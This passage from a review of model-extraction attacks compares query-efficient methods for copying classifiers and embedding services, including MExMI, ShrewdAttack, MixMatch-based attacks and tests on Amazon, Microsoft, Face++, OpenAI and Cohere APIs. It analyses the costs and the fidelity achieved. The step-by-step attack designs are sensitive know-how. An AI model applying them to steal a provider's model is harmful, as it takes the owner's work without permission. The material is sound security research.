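- report both accuracy and fidelity, along with the victim's accuracy
- leave the standard test set intact
- distinguish the query budget, which is an outside limit, from the number of queries the attack needs
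- relate the number of queries to the size of the task, for example by dividing it by the number of training images
- test each component of the attack separately.

By the last measure of cost, 4,000 queries to a CIFAR-10 victim are 0.08 per training image, and 20 million are 400.

All five rows of the table above fall under "original" data in this scheme. They differ in pretraining and in how the surrogate's architecture relates to the victim's, and Genç's row has no fidelity figure. The form of the victim's answers is also uncertain for Jagielski and colleagues' MixMatch attack. Dziedzic and colleagues classify the attack as using hard labels, while Oliynyk and colleagues list the paper under confidence scores. The difference probably matters little here, because a victim's soft labels for its own training images are nearly hard.

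Dziedzic and colleagues' shared-victim experiments break the rule about test sets because their MixMatch attacker took queries from the CIFAR-10 test set. That set has only 10,000 images, so 8,000 queries left at most 2,000 for measuring accuracy. It is also too small to have supplied the 8,000 additional images without victim answers that the study describes.

Results that meet all these criteria still may not be comparable, because training details matter too. *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reran the data-free attack with 20 million queries, a ResNet-34 victim and a ResNet-18 surrogate, the architectures Dziedzic and colleagues used. Accuracy was 31.2% instead of 87.2%.

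They also showed that better training can raise accuracy with the same queries. With 50,000 in-distribution queries and soft labels, a standard Knockoff Nets surrogate reached 91.6% accuracy. Raising the temperature to 100 increased this to 94.1%, and training first on smaller versions of the images increased it to 95.5%, slightly above the victim's 95.0%. The total gain of 3.9 points is larger than most gains from choosing queries.

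### Why the methods combine, and where their gains overlap

The four strategies change different parts of an attack. Active learning chooses which images the victim labels, semi-supervised learning uses the rest, and transfer or self-supervised learning supplies the features. The traffic-sign attacker could combine all four by downloading an ImageNet network, training it further on all 50,000 photographs without labels, choosing 1,000 to upload, and then training on the other 49,000 with pseudo-labels.

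Jagielski and colleagues called active and semi-supervised learning complementary and suggested that adding active learning might improve their attack. Dziedzic and colleagues tried this with MixMatch and found that it had a negligible effect.

A likely reason is that the strategies often correct the same errors. Suppose the surrogate is unsure about a stop sign photographed in the rain. Active learning would query the target model for its label. A semi-supervised surrogate might infer the label from similar photographs, and a good encoder might already place the picture among other stop signs. Once one method has corrected the error, the others can't reduce it further. The savings measured for each strategy separately therefore can't be multiplied to estimate the combined savings.

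The strategies can also complement each other. Features learned before the first query could ease active learning's cold-start problem. Zhao and colleagues designed their attack around this idea, using features learned from the unlabelled pool to choose the first queries and then relying increasingly on the victim's answers. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) combined more components: a pretrained model to filter the pool, contrastive learning, query selection, consistency regularisation and pseudo-labels.

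The final score of a combined attack can't show which components produced it. Finding out requires removing or adding components one at a time, as the next two studies did for some of theirs.

### MExMI

*MExMI* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2022) combined active learning, MixMatch and membership inference. Membership inference identifies images the victim was trained on, and it works because networks tend to make more confident predictions on their training images.

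A common way to do it is to train a *shadow model*, a stand-in for the victim whose training images the attacker knows. The attacker then trains a second classifier to distinguish the shadow model's outputs on its training images from its outputs on other images, and can apply that classifier to another model's outputs.

A shadow model trained on few images may be a poor stand-in. Xiao and colleagues estimate its quality from its training loss $l_s$ and its number of training images $n_s$:

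$$Q = -\log_{10}(l_s)\; n_s^{0.05}.$$

With 2,000 images and a loss of 0.0001, $Q$ is about 5.8. When $Q$ was at least 6, membership inference was almost as accurate as with a shadow model trained on the victim's own dataset. The attacker can therefore adjust the shadow model's training to raise $Q$ without sending any queries.

The attack adds three components to ActiveThief:

1. **Post-filter.** After each batch of queries, use the victim's probabilities to judge which images were in its training set. Give those images five times as much weight as the others when training the surrogate.
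2. **Pre-filter.** Before choosing the next batch, run membership inference on the surrogate's outputs for the remaining pool, and keep only the images that look like training images. This needs no queries, because the surrogate stands in for the victim. Active learning then chooses from the images that are left.
3. **Semi-supervised step.** After the last batch, use membership inference once more to collect likely training images from the pool. Train the surrogate with MixMatch on these unlabelled images and all the answered ones.

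The victim was a large WideResNet with 96.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the surrogate had the same architecture. The pool held the victim's 50,000 training images and 100,000 downscaled ImageNet images. The attacker sent 16,000 queries in eight batches and received soft labels. The table shows fidelity for three selection rules, averaged over five runs.

| Attack | Entropy | K-center | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
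| ActiveThief | 84.65% | 86.26% | 82.93% |
| With pre-filter only | 85.38% | 85.84% | 86.17% |
| With post-filter only | 85.48% | 87.68% | 84.57% |
| With both filters | 89.10% | 90.16% | 90.14% |
| With both filters and MixMatch | 92.41% | 94.06% | 94.07% |
| ActiveThief, pool of victim's training images only | 93.31% | 93.71% | 93.66% |

The highest fidelity, 94.07%, is 11.1 points above ActiveThief with the same selection rule. The filters account for 7.2 of those points and MixMatch for 3.9. Xiao and colleagues emphasise this gain, but it is measured against the weakest of the three baselines. With the other two rules, the total gain is 7.8 points, about four of them from the filters.

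The two filters together added more than the sum of their separate gains. With the DeepFool rule, they added 3.2 and 1.6 points separately and 7.2 together. The choice of selection rule mattered less in the complete attack, where K-center's initial 3.3-point lead over DeepFool disappeared.

Xiao and colleagues didn't test MixMatch without the filters, so the 3.9 points measure only what MixMatch adds once the filters are in place. They also didn't test a version with random queries, so the table doesn't show how much active learning contributed.

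The filters may have succeeded mainly by separating CIFAR-10 images from ImageNet ones. Every CIFAR-10 image in the pool was in the victim's training set, so an attacker who could recognise CIFAR-10 images would have found the training images. In another test, Xiao and colleagues trained a victim on half of CIFAR-10's training images and attacked it with ActiveThief. Fidelity was 92.3% when the pool was the half used to train the victim and 90.3% when it was the other half. Having the exact training images raised fidelity by two points, whereas replacing the mixed pool with only the victim's training images in the main experiment raised it by between 7 and 11 points.

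When a quarter of the pool came from the victim's training set, the combined attack reached 92.9% fidelity, compared with 81.1% for ActiveThief. It gained much less from a pool of the same size that contained none of the victim's training images, reaching 79.1%, compared with 76.3% for ActiveThief. In this second pool, the pre-filter alone lowered fidelity by two points. Xiao and colleagues attribute the drop to the filter discarding most of the pool when there were no training images to find.

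Jagielski and colleagues reached almost the same fidelity, 94.0%, with MixMatch and 4,000 random queries, though they attacked a different victim model and their pool had no irrelevant images. The comparison suggests that an attacker who already has a clean pool may not need the more complicated attack.

### ShrewdAttack

In *ShrewdAttack*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2023) combined query selection, a pretrained surrogate and consistency regularisation. They trained two victim models on Microsoft's Azure Custom Vision platform, one to classify scenes such as buildings and glaciers and the other to classify the clothing images in Fashion-MNIST. The surrogate was SqueezeNet, a small network. The attacker's pool combined held-out images from the victims' datasets with pictures from Google searches.

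The attack first uses *instance selection* to thin out the pool. An autoencoder compresses each image, a clustering algorithm groups similar images, and the attacker samples each cluster at several distances from its centre. This avoids near-duplicates while still covering the pool. The attack then proceeds in five rounds:

1. Run the surrogate on part of the thinned pool.
2. Query the victim only with images for which the surrogate's highest probability is below 0.9.
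3. Discard any answer in which the victim's own highest probability is below 0.9.
4. Train on the remaining answers. For the images on which the surrogate was confident, train it to agree with an average of its own earlier predictions.

The average in step 4 gives more weight to recent predictions. If $z_t$ is the prediction after $t$ passes through the data, the average $Z_t$ and the training target $\tilde z_t$ are

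$$Z_t = \alpha Z_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)z_t, \qquad \tilde z_t = \frac{Z_t}{1-\alpha^t},$$

where $\alpha$ controls how slowly the average changes. The average starts at zero, so early values are too small, and the division corrects them. After one pass, for example, $Z_1$ is $(1-\alpha)z_1$ and the target is $z_1$.

| | Scenes | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Images in pool | 16,450 | 40,626 |
| After instance selection | 3,786 | 10,759 |
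| Sent to victim | 1,204 | 2,150 |
| Victim's accuracy | 94.7% | 91.0% |
| Surrogate's accuracy, complete attack | 91.0% | 86.7% |
| Surrogate's accuracy, random choice instead of instance selection | 88.3% | 82.0% |
| Surrogate's accuracy, keeping all the victim's answers | 87.0% | 82.0% |

Discarding the victim's uncertain answers raised accuracy on scenes by four points, the largest measured effect. On Fashion-MNIST, it tied with instance selection at 4.7 points. When the pool contained only Google images, it added 5.0 and 5.3 points. Many of those images probably fitted none of the victim's classes well. In a sample of the clothing pictures, the victim was confident about only 30%.

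Steps 2 and 3 together select images that the victim has learned to classify but the surrogate hasn't. The attacker still pays for the discarded answers. This approach suits an attacker who wants an accurate model better than one who wants to copy the victim's uncertain decisions. Liu and colleagues measured only accuracy.

Adding a small number of unlabelled images through consistency regularisation improved accuracy further, but using more unlabelled than labelled images was less effective. No surrogate was trained from scratch, so pretraining could have contributed more than any of the measured components. The differences are also uncertain because the test set may have had only 300 images, a size consistent with all the surrogates' accuracies. A four-point gain would then mean 12 more images classified correctly.

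## Do the savings hold against commercial services?

The savings are much smaller against commercial services than in the laboratory. Researchers usually attack victim models they trained themselves, as in the ShrewdAttack experiments on Microsoft's platform, so they know the training data. An outsider attacking a provider's own model doesn't know the training data and can only collect inputs that seem suitable.

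Liang and colleagues tested the main strategies under these conditions. Semi-supervised learning reduced the number of queries by a factor of 1.3 to 2.6, compared with at least 16 in the best laboratory result. Choosing the queries usually made the copy slightly worse.

### Copying face and review classifiers

The targets were services that classify emotions in faces or sentiment in text. The face services came from Amazon, Microsoft and Face++, a Chinese computer-vision platform, and the text services from Amazon and Microsoft. Google's face service appears mainly in a comparison over time.

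Liang and colleagues used four public face datasets and two review datasets, IMDB for films and Yelp for restaurants. They kept 80% of each dataset as the attacker's pool and tested the surrogate on the other 20%. They counted queries in batches of 64. The face pools ranged from 50 batches (about 3,000 photographs) for FER+ to 417 batches (about 27,000) for EXPW, with 191 batches for RAFDB.

Microsoft had withdrawn its emotion service by 2023, when the researchers collected their own answers, so the face results for that service appear to come from answers recorded between 2020 and 2022. An attack can use recorded answers if it sends only unaltered photographs from a fixed pool.

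The table gives fidelity after random queries with the whole pool. The face surrogates started from random parameters and the text surrogates from pretrained language networks.

| Pool | Amazon | Microsoft | Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| KDEF (posed faces) | 77.8% | not available | 73.6% |
| RAFDB (faces from the internet) | 63.5% | 85.0% | 66.8% |
| EXPW (faces at social events) | 71.1% | 84.3% | 68.4% |
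| FER+ (small black-and-white faces) | 63.2% | 80.4% | 64.3% |
| IMDB | 84.3% | 86.4% | not tested |
| Yelp | 90.9% | 92.2% | not tested |

Fidelity ranged from 63% to 85% on faces and from 84% to 92% on reviews. With the same RAFDB photographs, the copy of Microsoft's service was over 20 percentage points more faithful than the copy of Amazon's. Liang and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including differences in emotion categories, training data and the processing of photographs and scores, but an outsider can't tell how much each one contributes.

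### A copy fits the pool it came from

The figures above are favourable to the attacker because the test images came from the same dataset as the queries. When Liang and colleagues tested the surrogates on other datasets, some did far worse. The surrogate that matched Amazon's predictions on 77.8% of KDEF's posed faces matched them on only 33% to 37% of the faces in the other three datasets.

Copies trained on EXPW generalized much better. The EXPW surrogate agreed with Microsoft's service on 83.1% of FER+ test images, more than the surrogate trained on FER+ itself. EXPW supplied about eight times as many queries as FER+, which probably helped. But the number of queries doesn't explain KDEF's failure, since KDEF and FER+ supplied similar numbers. KDEF's expressions are exaggerated, which makes them a poor guide to how a service classifies ordinary ones.

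The attacker's pool therefore has to resemble both the victim's training data and the inputs on which they will use the copy, but an outsider can check only whether it resembles those inputs.

### What pretraining added

For text, the copy was useless without pretraining and good with it. The table gives fidelity on IMDB reviews for two language networks, XLNet and RoBERTa.

| Surrogate | Amazon, from scratch | Amazon, pretrained | Microsoft, from scratch | Microsoft, pretrained |
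|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 36.39% | 84.50% | 65.78% | 86.19% |
| RoBERTa | 53.94% | 78.96% | 73.61% | 86.11% |

Amazon's service has four sentiment categories, so 36% is not far above guessing. The reviews alone seem to have been too few to teach XLNet both English and how the service labels sentiment.

On faces, pretraining on ImageNet or on VGGFace2, a face recognition dataset, helped only slightly. The attack seems to have used the whole pool in this comparison. Since pretraining helped most at small budgets in the CIFAR-10 experiments, it might have helped more here with a few hundred queries.

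Replacing plain stochastic gradient descent with a newer training algorithm, such as AdamW, also raised fidelity by about eight points on Amazon's face service and by more than three on Microsoft's. The depth and width of the network had little effect. Fidelity varied by less than 0.6 points between four ResNets on Amazon and by less than 0.2 on Face++.

### What MixMatch added

Each cell in the next table gives the fidelity from random queries alone, then the fidelity with MixMatch. The last column gives the fidelity from random queries with the whole pool, measured in a separate set of runs.

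| Queries | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, RAFDB | 68.9 → 70.3 | 73.8 → 75.0 | 77.4 → 78.7 | 79.4 → 80.6 | 81.4 → 82.5 | 83.3 → 83.9 | 84.4 |
| Microsoft, EXPW | 70.3 → 72.4 | 73.4 → 74.9 | 77.0 → 77.7 | 78.5 → 80.1 | 80.2 → 81.6 | 81.5 → 82.9 | 83.9 |
| Amazon, FER+ | 41.4 → 49.7 | 48.1 → 55.4 | 53.8 → 59.2 | 59.7 → 62.3 | not tested | not tested | 63.2 |

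MixMatch improved results at every query budget, by averages of 1.1 and 1.4 points on Microsoft and 5.9 points on Amazon. By interpolation between the random results, matching MixMatch would take 1.3 to 2.2 times as many random queries on Microsoft and 1.4 to 2.6 times as many on Amazon.

### What choosing the queries added

Liang and colleagues also tested K-center selection, measuring distances between the surrogate's internal features. The table gives the change in fidelity, in percentage points, compared with random queries.

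| Queries | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 6,144 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, RAFDB | −0.29 | −0.11 | +0.26 | +0.19 | +0.80 |
| Microsoft, EXPW | −1.38 | −1.43 | −0.34 | −0.65 | −0.53 |
| Amazon, RAFDB | −1.38 | −1.04 | −0.60 | −0.76 | +0.12 |

Random queries did better in 11 of the 15 comparisons. The code seems sound, because the same method gained 3 to 10 points on a local CIFAR-10 victim. Liang and colleagues blame the cold start, since the early surrogate represents faces poorly.

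This fits the RAFDB results, where the losses shrink or turn into gains as the budget grows. It fits EXPW less well, since random selection still did better there after 8,192 queries. K-center favours unusual images, which in EXPW's photographs of social events may often be blurred or badly cropped faces that are of little use for training the surrogate.

Another strategy alters photographs from the pool so that they lie near the surrogate's decision boundary, then queries the service with the altered versions. A common method of alteration improved fidelity in only 3 of 12 comparisons on Amazon and Face++, and all three were on Amazon with FER+.

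### Agreement on adversarial examples

An attacker who wants to fool the service needs a surrogate that agrees with it on altered images. Liang and colleagues measure this with *adversarial fidelity*. If $x'_i$ is an adversarial version of test image $x_i$, then over $N$ images

$$\text{adversarial fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[s(x'_i)=v(x'_i)].$$

Suppose the attacker alters a photograph of a calm face until the surrogate labels it sad. The image counts towards adversarial fidelity if the service also labels it sad, but not if the service still labels it calm. Liang and colleagues say in one sentence that the examples are made against the victim, and in the next that they are made against the surrogate. The second description must be the practical one, because projected gradient descent, the method they name, needs access to a network's internals. The method repeatedly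 changes the pixels in the direction that most increases the network's loss, while keeping the total change small.

Adversarial fidelity was far lower than ordinary fidelity. With 2,048 random queries from the FER+ pool, the surrogate agreed with Amazon's service on 59.7% of normal images and 18.6% of adversarial ones. MixMatch raised agreement on normal images to 62.3% but lowered it on adversarial images to 15.7%. It also lowered adversarial fidelity at the three smaller budgets, by 0.4 to 1.5 points.

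The proposed explanation is that MixMatch's mixing step smooths the surrogate's decision boundary. If the service's boundary bends sharply, the surrogate will miss the bends. Adversarial examples often lie close to these bends but few ordinary photographs do, so fidelity on ordinary photographs can still rise.

Liang and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly, and the smaller drops are within the variation between runs. But low agreement on adversarial examples also occurs with methods other than MixMatch and outside commercial services. In the Fashion-MNIST experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, repeated surrogates agreed on 93.4% of test images but only 67.1% of adversarial examples, even though the attacker had the victim's training images. Baltz and colleagues also found that surrogates with similar fidelity can differ on other measures, including fairness across groups.

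### Why MixMatch gained so little

Liang and colleagues attribute the difference between laboratory and commercial results partly to the victim models. They mistakenly describe the laboratory victim as a one-layer network, in contrast to the large networks behind commercial services. Jagielski and colleagues ran their MixMatch attack on a WideResNet-28-2, which has 28 layers. The single-hidden-layer networks in their paper were the victims in a different attack, which recovers the weights directly.

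The amount of unlabelled data is a more plausible cause. Jagielski and colleagues gave MixMatch all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, while Liang and colleagues paired each batch of answered photographs with an unanswered batch of the same size. If the attack used no others, a surrogate with 256 answers learned from only 256 unanswered photographs. The pairing can't have been that strict at every budget, because RAFDB had only 63 batches left after 128 batches of queries. Still, all the face pools were smaller than CIFAR-10, and Dziedzic and colleagues' results show how much a small pool can weaken MixMatch.

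But the pairing can't be the whole explanation, because with the same pairing, MixMatch raised fidelity by 7 to 30 points in the local CIFAR-10 test, and 1,024 queries with MixMatch beat 4,096 random queries.

Part of the difference is that the attacker had less to gain on Amazon. On CIFAR-10, querying the whole pool gave 93% fidelity, 43 points more than a surrogate trained with 1,024 random queries. On Amazon with FER+, the gap was nine points. MixMatch closed 38% to 75% of the gap on Amazon, about as well as it did on CIFAR-10, where it closed 19% to 69%. On Microsoft, it closed less than a fifth of the gap with 1,024 queries or fewer, so having less to gain doesn't explain those results.

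A mismatch between the pool and the victim's training data could be responsible if it made the service's answers erratic. But Microsoft's service was the easiest to copy with random queries, which suggests its answers were fairly regular.

Differing label sets don't explain the pattern either. MixMatch gained more on Amazon, even though Microsoft's seven emotions match the datasets' categories and Amazon's eight don't.

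Semi-supervised learning may also work less well on emotions than on the objects in CIFAR-10. Photographs of one person smiling and frowning can look more alike than photographs of two smiling strangers, so the clusters in a pool of faces may not correspond to emotions. Training MixMatch on RAFDB and EXPW with human labels would help show whether the photographs or Microsoft's answers caused the small gains.

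### The same services from 2020 to 2022

For *HAPI*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022) sent the same inputs to commercial services in different years and recorded over 1.7 million answers. Liang and colleagues used these answers to repeat the basic attack on each year's version of a service.

Each record contains only the top class and its score, so the researchers divided the remaining probability equally among the other classes. If a record shows "happy" with a score of 0.70, each of the other six emotions gets 0.05. The resulting soft labels therefore contain no information about which of the other classes the service scored higher.

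| Service and data | Period | Answers unchanged | Change in service's accuracy | Change in attack's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, FER+ | 2020–2021 | 96.1% | +3.0 | +5.9 |
| Microsoft, RAFDB | 2020–2021 | 99.8% | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Microsoft, EXPW | 2020–2021 | 99.4% | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| Amazon, IMDB | 2020–2021 | 83.2% | −1.1 | −2.4 |
| Amazon, IMDB | 2021–2022 | 99.4% | +0.1 | −0.2 |

The largest change came in 2021, when Microsoft's service became more accurate on FER+ and easier to copy, with the copy's fidelity rising by nearly six points. Liang and colleagues think an update brought the model closer to the kind of images in FER+, which would support the view that a well-matched pool helps the attacker. They found no clear sign that any provider had added defences against extraction.

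Updates can also make an existing copy out of date. Chen and colleagues found that the emotion services hardly changed, but that about 10% of Amazon's answers on IMDB differed between evaluations, averaged over all pairs of years. Nearly all of that change happened between 2020 and 2021. A perfect copy of the 2020 service would have agreed with the 2021 version on only 83% of the reviews.

The saved queries are worth little money. Microsoft charged $10 for 10,000 face queries in all three years, so labelling the whole EXPW pool would have cost about $27. On that pool, MixMatch with 4,096 queries performed as well as 8,192 random queries, saving about $4.

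### Other tests on live services

Zhao and colleagues got much better results with a self-supervised encoder and entropy-based selection. They attacked four services. Two were models they had trained on Microsoft's Azure platform with data they uploaded, and for one of these, a traffic-sign service, the attacker's pool was the victim's training set. The other two belonged to Clarifai, whose training data the researchers didn't know.

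Their 95.1% fidelity with 1,800 queries was for a copy of Clarifai's detector of explicit images, which has two categories and is probably easier to copy than a classifier of seven or eight emotions. The attacker also had 5,000 images collected for those two categories, half for each.

In local tests with 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries, the best encoder raised fidelity from 35.4% to 71.8%. But the baseline was very weak. Jagielski and colleagues reached 74.0% with the same number of random queries and no encoder, although they used a different victim and surrogate. The local tests don't show that the encoder would save many queries over a well-trained baseline.

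Not all later work on efficient extraction has tested live services. Zhu and colleagues (2024), for example, left them to future work. But in *Can't Hide Behind the API*, Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024) copied two commercial text encoders used for search, OpenAI's and Cohere's. They sent the services up to 8.7 million search queries and web passages, at an estimated cost of $88 for OpenAI and $68 for Cohere, and trained BERT networks to return the same vectors.

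The copies worked best on text similar to the pool's. The table gives a score out of 100 for how well each encoder ranks the top ten search results.

| Encoder | Original, same web passages | Copy, same web passages | Original, 17 other collections | Copy, 17 other collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | 71.1 | 71.8 | 52.8 | 47.1 |
| OpenAI | 71.7 | 68.8 | 52.5 | 46.7 |

Tamber and colleagues did not try to keep the number of queries low. At these prices, an attacker with plenty of suitable text can buy millions of answers.

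### Distillation of language models

Attacks on language models can be far larger than attacks on classifiers and have a different aim. In a joint advisory on distillation from September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accuse six companies based in China, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of collecting billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from US models through millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. By comparison, the largest face pool in Liang and colleagues' study had about 27,000 photographs. A classifier attack tries to reproduce a fixed set of labels, while these companies allegedly wanted training data to improve their own models' reasoning, coding and ability to act as agents. They would gain little from reproducing the original model's mistakes, so their aim is closer to accuracy than to fidelity. *From Models to Services*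 (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research on language-model services, cites an earlier finding that such imitation mostly copies a model's style and rarely its factual knowledge or abilities. The campaigns in the advisory target particular skills on a much larger scale, but the number of exchanges alone doesn't show how much ability they transferred.

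## Does the attacker copy the model or only buy labels?

An attacker with in-distribution data mostly buys labels. On CIFAR-10, a surrogate learns about as well from true labels as from the victim's answers, so the attack saves little beyond the cost of labelling. The attack is more useful when the victim was trained on data the attacker lacks, or when human labels are expensive. The surrogate is also an inexact copy. In the CIFAR-10 experiments that measured agreement, it reproduced nearly all of the victim's correct answers but at most about half of its mistakes.

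### The labelling-oracle argument

Research on model extraction commonly assumes that an attacker saves the cost of both collecting and labelling training data. Shafran and colleagues argue that the attacker often saves only on the labels, because current attacks rely on inputs from the victim's own distribution. An attacker who can obtain such inputs already has most of the data that the victim's owner had to collect. The attacker then uses the victim as a *labelling oracle*, a source of labels that could also have been bought elsewhere.

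Earlier researchers had described the attack in similar terms without treating this description as an objection. Jagielski and colleagues call their victim a labelling oracle and consider it natural for a thief to have unlabelled data and want labels for it. *Understanding Data Importance in Machine Learning Attacks* (2024) gives saving on labelling and preparing further attacks as practical reasons for querying with data from the victim's distribution.

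Researchers disagree about how easily attackers can get suitable data, which partly determines how serious the objection is. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) assumes that the attacker has no realistic data, because a dataset similar to the victim's is rarely available on the internet. In their review of attacks on image classifiers, Oliynyk and colleagues suggest that images of the same subject from another source may be the most practical case. The difficulty probably varies by task, since photos of road signs are easier to collect than medical scans.

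### How much data the attacker needs

Shafran and colleagues tested the argument by giving the attacker part of the victim's own training data. They used CIFAR-10 for images and MNLI for text, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The CIFAR-10 victim was 95.54% accurate. With 10% of the victim's training images, the surrogate reached 79.21%, and with 50% it reached 92.09%. The attacker therefore needed half of the victim's training data to come within four points of its accuracy.

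Better training can reduce the number of queries. Jagielski and colleagues' MixMatch surrogate reached 93.3% with 4,000 queries, fewer than the 5,000 images in Shafran and colleagues' 10% sample, but it also trained on the other 46,000 images without labels. This fits the labelling-oracle argument well, because MixMatch used far fewer labels but just as many images.

Transfer learning is a better counterexample because it also reduces the need for in-distribution images. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues reached 89.1% with a pretrained ResNet-18 and 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, about ten points more than Shafran and colleagues' surrogate, though against a different victim. The improvement came from the public model rather than the victim, but the attacker still relied on someone else's data, the labelled ImageNet photographs used for pretraining.

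### Soft, hard and true labels

If the victim only supplies labels, replacing its answers with true labels should make little difference. Shafran and colleagues found that surrogates trained on the victim's soft labels, its hard labels or true labels performed nearly equally well, with some exceptions when the attacker had little data.

On CIFAR-10, MixMatch also did about as well with 250 of the victim's answers as with 250 true labels. The gap of about one point was no larger than the usual variation between sets of 250 labelled images.

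Neither comparison is a demanding test, because both attackers queried the victim with its own training images, for which its hard labels are nearly the same as the true ones. On fresh images, a victim with 95.54% accuracy would give about 223 wrong labels in 5,000. The attacker would then buy slightly worse labels than a careful human could provide, which strengthens the argument. But those 223 labels could be the most valuable ones to an attacker who wants fidelity, because they show where the victim goes wrong.

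### Changing the answers to unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution queries, such as photographs of kitchens sent to a traffic-sign classifier, can work because the sign the victim assigns to a kitchen still depends on its boundaries between real signs. An attack that uses them therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the argument.

Shafran and colleagues removed this source of information by altering the victim's answers to unfamiliar inputs. If the answer for a photo of a kitchen no longer depends on the boundaries between signs, the attacker has to find inputs that resemble signs to learn the task. This change separates the attacker's prior knowledge of the data from how well the attack chooses its queries. In ordinary experiments, an attack can appear to choose queries well because the victim's answers to almost any natural image are informative.

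Shafran and colleagues conclude that access to in-distribution data matters more than the method of choosing queries. The small gains from active learning on deep networks fit this conclusion. They also argue that current evaluations misjudge how well extraction attacks perform, and that researchers should redefine the attacker's goals. But the altered victim is mainly a measurement tool. Most real classifiers have no such separation, so an attacker can still learn from their answers to unrelated photographs.

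### What a label is worth

Extraction makes financial sense for a thief only if the queries cost less than labelling the data in another way. If labelling the dataset costs $C$ and the attack needs $n$ queries, the break-even price per query is

$$p^* = \frac{C}{n}.$$

Shafran and colleagues put the cost of labelling CIFAR-10 at $2,400. An attack with 3,000 queries then breaks even at $0.80 per query, and one with 20 million synthetic queries at $0.00012. (Their text names Google for a figure that they derive from Amazon's price.)

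Actual prices are between those two figures. At Microsoft's price of $0.001 per face query, 3,000 queries would cost $3 and 20 million would cost $20,000, which is more than eight times the cost of labelling the whole dataset. An attacker who uses synthetic inputs to avoid collecting data can therefore spend far more on queries than the labels are worth.

The $0.80 figure makes the in-distribution attack look more profitable than it is, because it compares 3,000 queries with human labels for all 50,000 training images. Someone who can train a good model on 3,000 answers from the victim can probably train one on 3,000 human labels. Labeling all the images costs $2,400, or 4.8 cents each, so 3,000 labels would cost $144, and the attack saves $141 rather than almost $2,400. With MixMatch and 250 labels, it saves less than $12.

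The cost of collecting the images also matters. Suppose each image costs $c$ to collect, $\ell$ to label by hand and $q$ to send to the victim. The share of the total data cost that the attacker saves is

$$\frac{\ell - q}{c + \ell}.$$

If a label costs 4.8 cents and a query costs 0.1 cents, querying the model instead of buying labels cuts the cost of a labelled dataset by 98% when the images are free, 19% when each image costs 20 cents to collect, and less than 5% when each costs $1. The labelling-oracle argument is strongest when images are expensive and labels are cheap. It is weaker for a competitor that already owns the images, because its remaining cost would be mostly labels.

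These calculations leave out other costs of building a model. Jagielski and colleagues note that finding a good architecture, training algorithm and settings often costs more than training the final model. An attacker can avoid much of that work by copying published designs, but so can someone who trains on human labels. In their review, Oliynyk and colleagues say that how to price a model is an open question, and suggest the cost of querying it as a lower bound.

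### When the victim offers more than labels

The attack on the large ImageNet classifier is evidence that a victim can be better than a labelling service. Jagielski and colleagues defined success as beating a model trained on ImageNet's own labels, which is the control needed to test the labelling-oracle argument. Their best surrogate beat that model by two points.

The soft labels may have passed on some of what the victim learned from its billion Instagram images. On the top-5 measures, the advantage fell from about 0.9 to 1.4 points with 10% of the data to about 0.6 to 1.1 points when the attacker had labels for all 1.3 million images. This is consistent with Shafran and colleagues' finding that the exceptions occur when data are scarce.

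Part of the gain could come from the soft labels themselves. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) discusses *self-distillation*, in which a network learns from the outputs of another network of the same kind. The student can generalise better than its teacher even though it fails to match the teacher's predictions, so soft labels can improve training even when the teacher has no additional data. The ImageNet result shows that the victim's answers were more useful than the dataset's labels, but not how much of the benefit came from the Instagram images.

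Labels are also worth more in fields where only experts can provide them, a caveat Shafran and colleagues raise about medical data. Suppose a radiologist charges $2 to label an ultrasound image and a diagnostic service charges $0.001 per query. Labelling 5,000 images would cost $10,000 by hand and $5 through the service. At those prices, stealing labels from the service would be worthwhile even if the attacker learned nothing else about the model.

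Cheap labels don't guarantee an accurate model. Raj and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 copy of a gallbladder cancer classifier on frames from public videos, and the copy was about 19 percentage points less accurate than the victim. Medical images that match the victim's data can be as hard to get as the labels.

### Correct answers and mistakes

A thief may be satisfied with labels, but an attacker preparing adversarial examples wants the victim's particular behaviour. Fidelity can hide how little of that behaviour the surrogate has learned. If the victim's accuracy is $a$, and the surrogate repeats a share $r_c$ of its correct answers and a share $r_w$ of its mistakes, then

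$$\text{fidelity} = a\,r_c + (1-a)\,r_w .$$

In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues measured both shares after 45,000 queries with CIFAR-10 training images, using surrogates with the same architecture as their victims.

| Victim | Victim's accuracy | Correct answers repeated | Mistakes repeated | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | 91.8% | 94.8% | 43.6% | 90.6% |
| ResNet-34, from scratch | 93.6% | 98.4% | 21.1% | 93.5% |
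| ResNet-34, pretrained | 97.1% | 98.2% | 51.4% | 96.8% |

For the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, correct answers account for 92.15 points of the 93.5% fidelity and shared mistakes for only 1.35. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that the victim's accuracy limits fidelity, so more accurate victims are easier to copy. This is only a tendency, because fidelity can slightly exceed the victim's accuracy. Their pretrained ResNet-34 agreed with the SimpleNet victim on 91.95% of images, while the victim's accuracy was 91.76%. Jagielski and colleagues' best SVHN surrogate reached 97.6% fidelity to a victim with 97.4% accuracy.

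The copies may have repeated so few of the victims' mistakes because the victims made few mistakes on their own training images, whose labels the copies learned from. Oliynyk and colleagues also ran the attack with images from the harder CINIC-10 dataset, on which the victims probably made more mistakes. The next table gives the share of each victim's test mistakes that a pretrained ResNet-18 repeated, calculated from the study's figures for 45,000 queries.

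| Victim | CIFAR-10 queries | CINIC-10 queries |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | 23% | 43% |
| ResNet-34, from scratch | 30% | 43% |
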